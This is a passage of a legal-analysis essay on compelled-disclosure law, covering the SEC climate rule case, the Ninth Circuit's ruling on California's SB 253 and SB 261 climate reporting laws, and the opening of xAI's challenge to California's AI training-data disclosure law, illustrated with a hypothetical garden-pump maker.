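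The two sides also disagreed about whether a forecast can be "purely factual", which matters for any law that requires a company to assess its own risks. The SEC took its definition from a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision upholding health warnings on cigarettes. Under that definition, a disclosure is factual if it consists of facts and conclusions drawn from them, but not if it is an opinion that nobody could prove false. The SEC argued that a company predicting a material risk draws a conclusion from facts it knows. It also cited Judge Smith's ruling on share buybacks, which treated a company's reasons for a decision as factual.

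The Chamber objected that companies would have to give opinions on "hypothetical future risks" and guess what governments would do. It cited *Book People v. Wong* (2024), about a Texas law that made booksellers rate library books for sexual content. The Fifth Circuit had held that weighing many factors to reach a rating goes well beyond disclosing facts. The Chamber also quoted the Ninth Circuit's view in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided after the SEC had filed its brief, that a business's opinion about how children might encounter harmful content is not purely factual.

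A forecast is closer to an opinion than the SEC admitted. If the pump maker reports that a serious flood is reasonably likely within ten years, ten years without one do not prove the report wrong. Such a judgment is not quite a fact, even though courts can review whether it was honest under *Omnicare*.

The Chamber's position has a more serious problem. To show that the rule went further than necessary, the Chamber pointed to the "admirable success" of existing law, under which companies disclose material climate risks "on the same terms as all others". But those terms include Item 105, which already requires companies to discuss hypothetical future risks. If forecasting alone triggered strict scrutiny, Item 105 would be subject to it too. The Chamber therefore needed some other objection to the climate rule, such as its subject or level of detail.

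The challengers had a stronger argument against the disclosures' subject matter. The Chamber applied Justice Thomas's words about abortion in *NIFLA* to climate risks and emissions, calling them anything but uncontroversial. The Supreme Court had also called climate change a controversial subject in *Janus* (2018), a case about union fees. The SEC replied that a statement is controversial only if it is an integral part of a live political or moral debate, not merely because it has some connection with a disputed issue. The rule did not require companies to say what causes climate change or what anyone should do about it.

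The SEC's answer works well for the weather costs, because a company could report its flood repairs without saying whether climate change had caused the flood. It works less well for the risk section, where a company that listed river flooding under "climate-related risks" would arguably accept that the two are connected. Seventeen First Amendment scholars supported the SEC in a brief filed by the Knight Institute, which describes it in *Iowa v. Securities Exchange Commission* (2024).

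### How far the conflict-minerals case applied

The Chamber's closest precedent was *NAM*, the conflict-minerals case. The SEC distinguished it by arguing that the D.C. Circuit had refused to apply *Zauderer* because of what the mandatory phrase implied about a company's ethics, whereas the climate rule let companies use their own words.

Judge Randolph's opinion also confined *Zauderer* to advertising and point-of-sale labels, which would exclude an annual climate report. The SEC responded elsewhere in its brief by citing *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2020), in which the D.C. Circuit declined to limit the test in that way. That decision had already weakened Randolph's limit by the time the Chamber relied on his opinion.

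Randolph had also demanded proof that the label would work. The SEC tried to avoid that demand by claiming only that its rule would inform investors, and it denied any wish to change how companies deal with climate change. Oregon defended its drug-price law similarly. The Chamber responded with Judge Kavanaugh's argument from the meat-label case that an interest in giving people information would justify every disclosure law. The SEC answered that its interest was narrower and older, since Congress had set out in 1933 to inform investors.

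The Chamber argued that the rule's real goal was to assign moral responsibility for climate change, and noted that it was seven times as long as the SEC's rules on other risks, such as cybersecurity. A group of law and finance professors who supported the challengers argued that activists would use the disclosures to organize boycotts and protests.

The complaint about blame fits the emissions figures much better than the flood risk. The pump maker's flood disclosure describes a harm it might suffer, while its emissions report shows how much it contributes to a harm that mostly falls on other people. The SEC wanted the figures for investors because a company with high emissions would pay more under a carbon tax. That reason is sound, but critics could use the same figures to rank companies by the damage they do. Even so, reporting a number of tons is very different from applying the conflict-minerals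 label.

### Authority and evidence

The challengers also attacked the SEC's authority to adopt the rule and its reasons for doing so.

Schedule A of the Securities Act of 1933 lists what a company must disclose before it sells securities. The Act also lets the SEC require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. The SEC read these words, and similar ones in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, to cover whatever is important to investors' decisions. It had done so since the 1930s, when it began requiring companies to disclose lawsuits that might affect the value of their shares. It added rules on environmental compliance in the 1970s and guidance on climate change in 2010.

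The Chamber read the same words as a catch-all covering only items like those on the list, which it described as financial and material to a security's value. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. The Chamber argued that the doctrine applied to forcing thousands of companies to discuss climate change, which it estimated would cost billions of dollars a year.

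The SEC's history supports the duty to disclose flood risk better than the duty to disclose emissions. Its earlier environmental rules concerned what laws and lawsuits would cost a company. In 1975, it considered requiring comprehensive disclosure of companies' effects on the environment but declined. The SEC explained in 2024 that it had found almost no investor interest at the time and that the evidence had since changed, but the Chamber thought the 1975 decision was right.

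The attack on the SEC's reasoning resembled the one that defeated the buyback rule. The Chamber argued that existing rules left no gap to fill, because the SEC had long said they required companies to disclose material environmental information. The SEC replied that the resulting disclosures were inconsistent, hard to compare and often boilerplate.

The Chamber also relied on a study that Professor Daniel Taylor had submitted during the comment period. Taylor used an event study, which tests whether share prices react when information comes out, and found no evidence that emissions figures were material to investors. The SEC's adopting release did not mention him. The agency's lawyers said it had addressed his concern by requiring companies to disclose only material emissions, but the Chamber argued that this change did not answer his evidence. It added that if emissions were seldom material,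 companies would spend money checking whether theirs were, and investors would gain little.

The SEC also admitted it did not know how many more companies would have to make climate disclosures. A court that followed Judge Smith's approach to buybacks might therefore have rejected the First Amendment challenge to the rule but still struck it down as poorly reasoned.

### The SEC drops its defense

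Nine petitions against the rule reached various appeals courts within ten days of its adoption. The Fifth Circuit briefly blocked the rule, but the cases soon moved to the Eighth Circuit. On April 4, 2024, the SEC stayed its own rule until the litigation ended. It still considered the rule lawful, but it wanted the case to proceed in an orderly way and did not want companies to prepare for a rule the court might strike down. The stay later allowed new commissioners to keep the rule from taking effect without repealing it.

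The parties finished their briefs in September 2024, and President Trump returned to office in January. On February 11, 2025, Mark Uyeda, the SEC's acting chairman, announced that he was taking action on the rule. The SEC (2025) sent his statement to the court and asked it not to schedule oral argument while the commissioners considered what to do. On March 27 the agency withdrew its defense, and its lawyers could no longer make the arguments in their brief.

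The March letter also pointed out that the judges would not need to decide the First Amendment question if they set the rule aside on other grounds. Avoiding that question was probably in the SEC's interest, because the agency enforces many other disclosure rules that a broad ruling on compelled speech could have endangered.

That left only the intervenors to defend the rule. They were a group of states and the District of Columbia that had joined the case in 2024 to support it. On April 4, they asked the court to hold the case in abeyance, meaning to suspend it without deciding it. They said this would preserve the status quo and save judicial resources while the SEC decided what to do. They also had a good tactical reason to wait, because the SEC could still repeal the rule if they won, while a loss might permanently limit the agency's powers.

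The challengers wanted an immediate decision. The court sided with the intervenor states on April 24 and told the SEC to report within 90 days whether it would reconsider the rule. If the agency did not plan to reconsider, it had to say whether it would adhere to the rule if the challengers lost.

On July 23 the SEC answered that it did not intend to reconsider the rule "at this time" and asked the court to decide the case. It declined to say what it would do if the court upheld the rule, because the commissioners would have to vote on that. It said a ruling could settle the dispute about its power to require these disclosures.

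### Why the court would not decide for the agency

On September 12, 2025, the Eighth Circuit refused to decide *Iowa v. Securities and Exchange Commission* and suspended the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking or defended it again. The court wrote that the agency was responsible for deciding whether to repeal, change or defend the rule. It added that waiting would not seriously harm the challengers, because the rule was not in force.

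The order is only a paragraph long, but its reasoning is easy to infer. To repeal a rule, an agency has to publish a proposal, request comments, explain why it changed its position and defend the result if someone sues. If the court had struck down the climate rule at the SEC's invitation, the rule would have been gone without the agency taking any of these steps.

A ruling would also have lasted longer than a repeal, because future commissioners can readopt a repealed rule but could not easily get around a court decision that the SEC lacks the power to adopt it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* criticizes the SEC's approach as a departure from the norms of legal procedure and questions whether the agency still deserves the usual presumption that officials are acting properly.

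The challengers had a fair complaint too. They had sued over a rule that had not been rescinded, finished their briefs and received no ruling. On May 7, 2026, the SEC gave them a chance to try again by telling the court that it would reconsider the rule after all and would not renew its defense. The next day, the State of Iowa filed the *Consolidated Motion to Lift Abeyance* (2026) for all the challengers, asking the court to strike down the rule or at least hear argument. The SEC consented to the motion.

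Iowa's motion relied on *Airlines for America v. Department of Transportation*, a February 2026 decision in which the full Fifth Circuit held that a court must strike down a rule when the agency concedes that it broke the Administrative Procedure Act. The comparison was strained because the Department of Transportation had admitted a specific error, relying on a study without giving the public a chance to comment on it. The SEC had only stopped defending its rule and expressed concerns about its authority and the rule's costs. Iowa seemed to recognize the difference, since it suggested as a fallback that the SEC should have to say whether it thought the rule complied with the Act.

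The intervenor states argued that the SEC had not conceded any violation and that the court did not have to act on the agency's "say-so". On May 21 the Eighth Circuit (2026) denied the motion without giving reasons and asked the SEC for another status report by August 31.

### The proposed repeal

Eight days later the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. By then it had three Republican commissioners and no Democrats. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on June 3, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) gave August 3 as the deadline for comments.

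*SEC Climate Rescission* (Dewey, 2026) explains that the SEC gave a legal reason and a separate policy reason. The legal reason is that the agency may require only disclosures comparable to the items Congress listed in Schedule A and in related provisions of the 1934 Act. This is close to the Chamber's 2024 argument and nearly the opposite of the SEC's own at the time, although Congress had not changed the statute. The policy reason is that climate disclosures go well beyond the concerns of securities law. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, quoted in E&E News' *SEC proposal pulls the plug on climate disclosures*, added that disclosure duties should not in practice dictate how companies behave.

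If a court accepts the legal argument, future commissioners could not use the statute's catch-all language to require information unlike the items Congress listed, on climate or any other subject. If the SEC relies on that argument only in its own repeal, later commissioners could return to the broader reading, as long as they explained why.

Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists questions the SEC asked the public, including whether it should keep parts of the rule, whether a lighter version would serve investors better, and whether companies had spent significant money preparing to comply. Asking these questions may help the SEC defend a repeal, since courts expect an agency that changes course to consider alternatives and the people who relied on the old policy.

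A lawsuit over the repeal is likely. Investor advocates have questioned whether the repeal is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that public pension fund managers asked the SEC to keep the disclosures because the information is not always available elsewhere. Benjamin expected a repeal to take years.

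As of December 1, 2026, the Climate Litigation Database listed no decision on the rule's legality. Its latest entry was a June 1 letter in which the SEC told the court about the proposed repeal. The case has therefore produced no precedent on compelled speech. A state could borrow from the SEC's 2024 brief to argue that a forecast of risk can be a fact, but no judge has adopted that argument and the SEC no longer makes it.

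The rule has lapsed in practice, though no court has struck it down. The intervenor states kept the case open, but they could not lift the SEC's stay or enforce the rule themselves. The SEC could abandon the climate rule easily because it had adopted the rule on its own initiative. A rule that Congress requires by statute is harder to abandon, although SEC staff still relaxed one such rule, on conflict minerals, in 2017.

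## California climate reports: Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

California passed climate disclosure laws in 2023, five months before the SEC adopted its rule. Business groups challenged these laws as compelled speech too, and this time an appeals court addressed that claim. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* that California can probably make companies report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It also ruled that the state probably cannot make them report emissions from elsewhere in their supply chains or from the use of their products, or publish an assessment of how climate change might hurt them. The ruling on that assessment is the most direct appellate decision so far on whether a state can require a company to judge the risks it faces.

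### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 on October 7, 2023. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, covers American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, later wrote the AI law SB 53. Senator Henry Stern wrote SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, which sets the threshold at $500 million. The court put the number of companies covered at roughly 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Unlike the SEC's rule, both laws cover companies that are not publicly traded.

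Suppose the garden-pump maker sells pumps in California and has grown to $1.2 billion in annual revenue, so both laws apply to it. Under SB 253 it must report its greenhouse gas emissions every year, using a common accounting standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The 2026 report covers only Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Scope 3 reporting was due to begin in 2027. The legislature expected Scope 3 figures to be imprecise, so it ruled out penalties for mistakes made in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

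SB 261 requires the pump maker to publish a report every two years describing its climate-related financial risk and the measures it has adopted to reduce or adapt to that risk. The statute defines the risk as a material risk of harm to the company's immediate and long-term financial outcomes, from physical causes such as floods or from the transition to a lower-carbon economy. The report must follow the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international group of companies and investors. Under these recommendations, the company discloses how it oversees climate risk, how the risk affects its strategy, how it manages the risk, and what figures and targets it uses.

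The pump maker would therefore write about the river beside its factory, the chance that a carbon tax will raise its electricity bill, and perhaps whether drought restrictions will stop gardeners from buying pumps. The TCFD also recommends that a company describe how its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less. If the pump maker cannot complete part of the report, it must explain the gap. A company that ignores the law faces a penalty of up to $50,000 a year, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm representing the challengers.

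### From the district court to the Ninth Circuit

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the two statutes violated the First Amendment, that federal law overrode them, and that California was regulating business outside its borders. Judge Otis Wright of the federal district court in Los Angeles dismissed the last two claims in February 2025. He had already refused to decide the First Amendment claim without a trial record, and Mondaq reports that he postponed that decision until after discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence.

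The business groups then asked him for a preliminary injunction, which would block both laws while the suit continued. He refused on August 13, 2025. He found that the laws regulate commercial speech and, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *California Wins Key Victory in Ongoing Challenge to Its Climate Disclosure Laws*, that the groups had not shown they were likely to win their First Amendment challenge to either law.

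On appeal, the groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025) that the reports are not commercial speech and are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the laws fail every level of scrutiny. Their most specific objection, as quoted by Legal Newsline, was that companies would have to guess what steps governments might take and how those steps "could affect the company decades into the future". Morrison Foerster (2025) lists their further arguments that investors' curiosity does not justify compelling companies to speak, that nobody had shown the laws would meaningfully cut emissions, and that the state had no proof of widespread corporate deception.

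The first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026. By November 10, 2025, the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the groups' request for a temporary block, so the groups applied to the Supreme Court that day. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit (2025) blocked enforcement of SB 261 during the appeal but declined to block SB 253. The groups withdrew their Supreme Court application, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025).

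The Ninth Circuit's order was two sentences long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought that SB 261 was probably unconstitutional, or only that a company could not take back a report once it was published. Lawyers disagreed about whom the order protected. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* reads it as covering only members of the groups that had sued. The California Air Resources Board, which enforces both laws, soon made that question less pressing by announcing that it would not enforce the January deadline against anyone.

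Three judges heard argument in January 2026 and ruled ten months later. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a trial judge visiting from New York, joined her. Judge Mark Bennett concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part.

### The social media precedent

The Ninth Circuit had drawn the line between commercial facts and compelled opinions in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a social media case that Judge Koh later distinguished from the Oregon case. It concerned a 2022 California law that required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, how they moderated such posts and how many they had acted on. The state's attorney general would publish the reports.

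X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. The district court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous panel, reversed. He held that the reports were not commercial speech, because a platform that defines hate speech in a public report reveals its opinion on a political question as well as describing its service. The law also made platforms describe their practices in the state's categories, even if they did not think about their own rules that way.

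Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the law probably failed it. Smith thought California could have asked for less. For example, it could have required platforms to say whether they moderated a certain category of posts without defining the category, or to provide a sample of removed posts without explaining why they had removed them. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce this part of the law.

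*X Corp.* left it hard to tell which company reports are commercial speech. Courts in the Ninth Circuit start with the narrower definition in *Central Hudson*, speech that proposes a transaction. In close cases they also consider three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. In WLF (2025), the Washington Legal Foundation argued that California's climate reports satisfy none of the three. It may be right about mandatory reports, which companies publish to comply with the law. But on that reasoning even a bare count of tons emitted would receive strict scrutiny, a conclusion Nguyen did not reach.

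### Emissions from a company's own operations

Nguyen held that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions". WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparing these reports to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may mean lower returns. The pump maker's lenders would want to know how much coal-fired electricity it uses, because a carbon tax would make that electricity more expensive. She noted that, unlike the laws that had recently received strict scrutiny, SB 253 does not require any company to accept blame, attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

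This reasoning extends the category of commercial speech well beyond advertising. In the conflict-minerals case, Judge Randolph had left open whether an annual report was commercial. Nguyen treated a report as commercial because investors could use it, even though it may never reach a customer.

Nguyen then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the lenient *Zauderer* test was available, as Judge Koh had done with Oregon's drug-price reports. She accepted two of California's three interests as substantial: giving investors accurate emissions data and reducing emissions. She rejected the third, preventing misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state had argued that some companies advertise their environmental virtues in ways that mislead consumers. Nguyen found no evidence that companies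 that discuss climate change routinely mislead anyone. She added that a company with green branding that lobbies against climate laws is not necessarily deceiving its customers.

The state could win despite a finding that the law did not prevent deception, because intermediate scrutiny does not require a law to do so. Under the narrowest reading of *Zauderer*, that finding would have ruled out the lenient test.

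The business groups also argued that SB 253 was too broad because California could have limited it to publicly traded companies or estimated the emissions itself. Nguyen rejected both suggestions. Private companies also borrow money and seek investors, and a state official's estimate of the pump maker's fuel use would probably be less accurate than a figure the company took from its own bills.

### Evidence that reporting reduces emissions

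Nguyen credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. California therefore had evidence that a disclosure requirement had changed the outcome the government cared about, while the SEC had no such evidence when it defended the conflict-minerals label.

Two studies from 2021 found effects of about this size. Benedikt Downar and colleagues examined a British rule that from 2013 required listed companies to state their emissions in their annual reports. They compared these companies' industrial sites with those of European companies outside the rule. Emissions at the British companies' sites fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, and profit margins did not change significantly. The sites already reported their emissions to the European carbon market, so the rule put largely public figures where shareholders would see them.

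Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang studied American power plants under a federal reporting program that began in 2010. Plants that had to report reduced their emission rates by 7 percent, and the effect was stronger at plants with publicly traded owners. However, companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the plants that did not report, so part of the reported improvement was not a real reduction.

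That kind of shifting is harder under SB 253 because a company has to report a total for all its sites. It could still lower the total by paying a supplier to do its most polluting work. If the pump maker closed its own foundry and bought castings elsewhere, its Scope 1 figure would fall even if the new supplier polluted more. Only a Scope 3 report would show the difference. Both studies measured emissions at the companies' own plants, so they offer less evidence about purchased electricity.

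Even so, the evidence is good enough for intermediate scrutiny, which requires a real and material effect rather than a complete solution. The evidence would have mattered less if California had claimed only to inform investors, as Oregon claimed only to inform drug buyers. But California also said it wanted to change how companies behave, and a state that declares such a goal should expect a court to ask whether its law achieves it.

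### Emissions in the supply chain

Scope 3 reports describe what suppliers and customers emit. Nguyen held that these reports are not commercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and have too little connection to a company's own operations and capital transactions. She therefore applied strict scrutiny.

The pump maker's largest Scope 3 figure would probably come from the electricity its customers use to run the pumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sells 4 million pumps in a year. It assumes each will use 100 kilowatt-hours a year for five years, and that generating one kilowatt-hour releases 0.35 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The total is 700,000 metric tons. If gardeners run their pumps half as much as the company assumed, the true figure is 350,000 tons, and the company may never find out.

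Nguyen relied on this weakness in the data. A company can ask its suppliers for figures or use stand-ins such as industry averages. She thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the report when the state had less burdensome options, such as voluntary reporting or making its own estimates. She also considered the connection between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions "too attenuated". The state's interest in cutting emissions did not justify the mandate either, because the state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces them.

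Nguyen accepted state estimates as an alternative to Scope 3 reports but not to Scope 1 and 2 reports. These positions are compatible because a pump maker knows its own fuel use better than any official does, but has no such advantage in estimating how long someone in Fresno runs one of its pumps. Strict scrutiny is also less tolerant than intermediate scrutiny when the government could have used a less restrictive method.

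The line between a company's own conduct and other people's is less clear than the opinion suggests. Scope 2 emissions also come from sources the company doesn't own. The pump maker calculates them by multiplying the electricity on its bill by an emission rate for its utility or region, and that rate is often an average. Some Scope 3 emissions are just as easy to estimate, including those from employees' flights, for which the company has every receipt. Ownership of the source matters less than whether the company has reliable records. A legislature could therefore write a narrower law covering only the Scope 3 categories that companies can document.

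Nguyen's point about investors is weakest for industries whose products burn fuel. A gasoline carmaker's factories emit far less than its customers do on the road. If a government restricts gasoline cars, the company loses sales, so its Scope 3 figure may be the best single indicator of its exposure to such restrictions. The figure is much less informative for most other companies, but SB 253 required all of them to report it.

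### The climate-risk report

Nguyen held that SB 261 is probably unconstitutional in its entirety. In her view, the law compels noncommercial speech because the information it demands includes "subjective ideological assessments". WilmerHale quotes her as writing that in practice the law makes companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question".

Morrison Foerster separates two strands in Nguyen's reasoning. The first is that companies must predict the likelihood of future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which they cannot look up in their records. The second is that the law makes companies say how climate change *should* influence their business models and plans. She concluded that this goes beyond economic information connected to a transaction and forces companies to express value judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework that the state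 has chosen.

SB 261 then failed strict scrutiny. Nguyen thought California could inform investors by encouraging companies to disclose climate risks voluntarily. The state had not shown that the reports would reduce emissions, and it could regulate emissions directly instead.

Neither alternative would inform investors as well as the report. A company with a serious flood problem has a reason not to disclose it voluntarily, so a voluntary system may miss the companies that investors most need to hear from. The state could offer tax benefits or easier access to public contracts, but a company facing large losses might still stay silent. Direct limits on emissions would give investors no information about floods, and would cost the pump maker much more than writing a report. These limits count as less restrictive only because a court applying strict scrutiny considers the burden on speech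 and ignores other burdens. This reasoning lets a court reject almost any disclosure duty meant to change behavior, because the legislature can usually regulate the behavior instead.

Nguyen's reading of SB 261 is open to dispute. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of California, argued that the law requires factual information about risk, not opinions about climate change. The statute's wording partly supports this, because it requires companies to report the measures they *have adopted*. The pump maker could meet that requirement by reporting from its records that it built a flood wall in 2024. Koh had called a drug maker's reasons for a price increase "historical fact", and building a flood wall fits that description better than a motive does. The TCFD's recommendations likewise cover how climate risks affect a company's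 strategy, not how they should affect it.

Scenario analysis gives Nguyen a better basis for her view. To describe how its strategy would hold up if warming stays below 2°C, the pump maker has to imagine the policies that would achieve this, such as a high carbon tax or a ban on some kinds of power plant, and decide which are plausible. Two companies with identical factories could give very different answers, partly because their managers have different views of politics.

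Some of the law's duties are close to factual, such as reporting a flood wall, while others plainly call for judgment, such as discussing climate scenarios. The majority nevertheless found the whole law likely unconstitutional.

### Whether the reasoning also covers ordinary risk factors

If the pump maker were publicly traded, Item 105, the SEC's risk-factor rule, would already require it to warn investors about any material risk from the river or the carbon tax. It could use almost the same paragraph to comply with SB 261. California also accepts a report prepared under another government's rules, as long as it contains the required information. The Ninth Circuit's ruling probably prevents California from requiring this paragraph, although companies have written similar ones for the SEC for decades.

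Nguyen's description of prediction fits Item 105 very closely. New legislation, lawsuits and damage to reputation are among the most common subjects in risk sections, and SpaceX warned investors about all three in its prospectus in connection with its chatbot. If a duty to predict such events were enough to make speech noncommercial, Item 105 would also have to survive strict scrutiny. Prediction therefore cannot be the whole reason for the result unless the Ninth Circuit is prepared to put much of securities law at risk.

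The connection to a transaction does not clearly distinguish the two duties either. Item 105 applies to companies that sell securities or have listed them, while SB 261 also covers companies with no public investors. But SB 253 covers private companies too, and Nguyen held that their Scope 1 and 2 reports bear on capital transactions. She reasoned that emissions may signal lower returns, which SB 261 requires companies to address directly. A bank considering a loan to the pump maker would learn more from an honest account of the flood risk than from the factory's emissions total. If usefulness to investors makes speech commercial, the argument that the required reports are commercial speech is stronger for SB 261 than for SB 253.

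The two holdings are consistent only if a report can lose its commercial status because it contains judgments, even when those judgments are useful to investors. That is an unusual way to use the distinction between fact and opinion. An advertisement that calls a pump the finest in America states an opinion but is still commercial speech. If a required disclosure is not purely factual, *Zauderer*'s lenient test does not apply, and courts would normally use intermediate scrutiny. Nguyen's approach instead subjected SB 261 to strict scrutiny.

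A better distinction is that California chose the subject. Item 105 requires each company to disclose its most important risks, so a manager who considers climate risk trivial can leave it out. Under SB 261 the same manager has to publish a report on climate risk, even if only to conclude that it is small. Investor advocates would reply that this is the benefit of the law. The Environmental Defense Fund told the court that investors need reliable climate information, and investors can compare companies more easily when all of them address the same subject. But the SEC also chooses subjects. For example, it requires companies to describe how they assess and manage cybersecurity risks and how changes in interest rates could affect them.

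The remaining explanation, the political controversy over climate change, cannot be sufficient by itself, because the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements concern the same subject and survived. The majority's position is most defensible if it applies only when the state requires a judgment about the future, on a politically contested subject, in terms the state has prescribed. Item 105 requires judgments about the future, but it does not single out a contested subject or prescribe how to discuss it. This reading also fits *X Corp.*, in which platforms had to discuss contested categories in the state's vocabulary.

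That reading would let the Ninth Circuit strike down SB 261 without threatening ordinary risk factors, but it makes the law harder to predict. Interest rates or cybersecurity could become as politically charged as climate change, and the same disclosure duty might then fall under a different test. Companies that oppose a duty would have a reason to make its subject controversial. Item 105 can also draw on a long history of investor disclosure that SB 261 is too new to rely on.

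### What remains open

The ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the suit continues. Judge Wright has not yet ruled on the merits. Both sides can add evidence, and the most important evidence still missing is probably proof that Scope 3 or risk reports change anything. Such proof would help California less under strict scrutiny than under intermediate scrutiny, because the state would still have to explain why a less restrictive method would not work. Nguyen's classification of Scope 3 reports and SB 261 as noncommercial speech is mostly a legal conclusion, so new evidence is less likely to change it.

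The majority also sent back the question of severability, or whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. According to Slack, California's lawyer had accepted at oral argument that a severability analysis was appropriate. If Wright decides the provisions cannot be separated, he would probably have to block Scope 1 and 2 reporting too, even though the Ninth Circuit found it likely constitutional.

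California courts generally ask whether the invalid words can be removed cleanly from the text, whether the remainder works without them, and whether the legislature would have passed it anyway. The first two conditions look easy to meet, because Scope 3 reporting had a later start date and a company can count its own fuel without information about its suppliers. It is less certain that the legislature would have passed SB 253 without Scope 3, which was a large part of what made it more ambitious than other reporting laws. Still, since the legislature wanted companies to report all three figures, it would probably have preferred a law requiring the first two to no law at all.

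The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, one day after the decision, which did not change that deadline. According to *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision* (Mirza, 2026), the ruling let those reports move forward but halted Scope 3 reporting and SB 261.

Either side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. WilmerHale calculated that a petition would generally be due around November 23, and the Dispute Index's update on that date still described rehearing as open to both sides. Nguyen was the only Ninth Circuit judge to join the majority opinion in full, because Bennett dissented in part and Matsumoto was a visiting judge. That may make her colleagues more willing to rehear the case. The Supreme Court could also affect the case through the drug makers' petition against Oregon, because Nguyen relied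 on the same interest in correcting "information asymmetries" when she upheld the emissions reports.

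## AI training-data summaries: xAI v. Bonta

California also requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data under a law called AB 2013. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, and a federal district court ruled against it in March 2026. *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) describes the company's appeal as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, nine days after it ruled on California's climate reports.

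### Who must publish a summary, and what goes in it

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and the first training-data summaries were due on January 1, 2026. The law covers anyone who builds a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and offers it to the public in California. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies such a system. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no size threshold, applies to both free and paid systems, and covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts a few security, aviation and defense systems.

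Suppose the garden-pump maker downloads a model that another company has released for general use, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on repair manuals and 20,000 customer emails, and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. The pump maker is now probably a developer under AB 2013, although it has never trained a model from scratch.

Its summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. Most concern facts about the datasets. The pump maker would name their sources or owners, describe the kinds of data in them, and give the number of data points, which can be a range. It would say when it collected the data and first used it, whether it bought or licensed any, whether any is personal information or under copyright, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated)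 data. Two topics concern purposes, namely how the data serves the system's intended purpose and why the developer cleaned or modified it.

The statute calls all this a "high-level summary" but does not specify how much detail is enough. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that California's attorney general had issued no guidance on the question as of January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries by then. OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI has also posted a summary, which is about as general. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

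### The compelled-speech claim

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. Its motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026), called AB 2013 a "content- and viewpoint-based requirement that triggers and fails strict scrutiny". xAI also claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment.

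The content argument relied partly on the law's exemptions. Sokhansanj considers that argument weak because an exemption for defense systems depends on a system's purpose and favors no opinion. The viewpoint argument was that the law's supporters wanted to expose biased training data, so the state was indirectly pressing developers to change their models' output.

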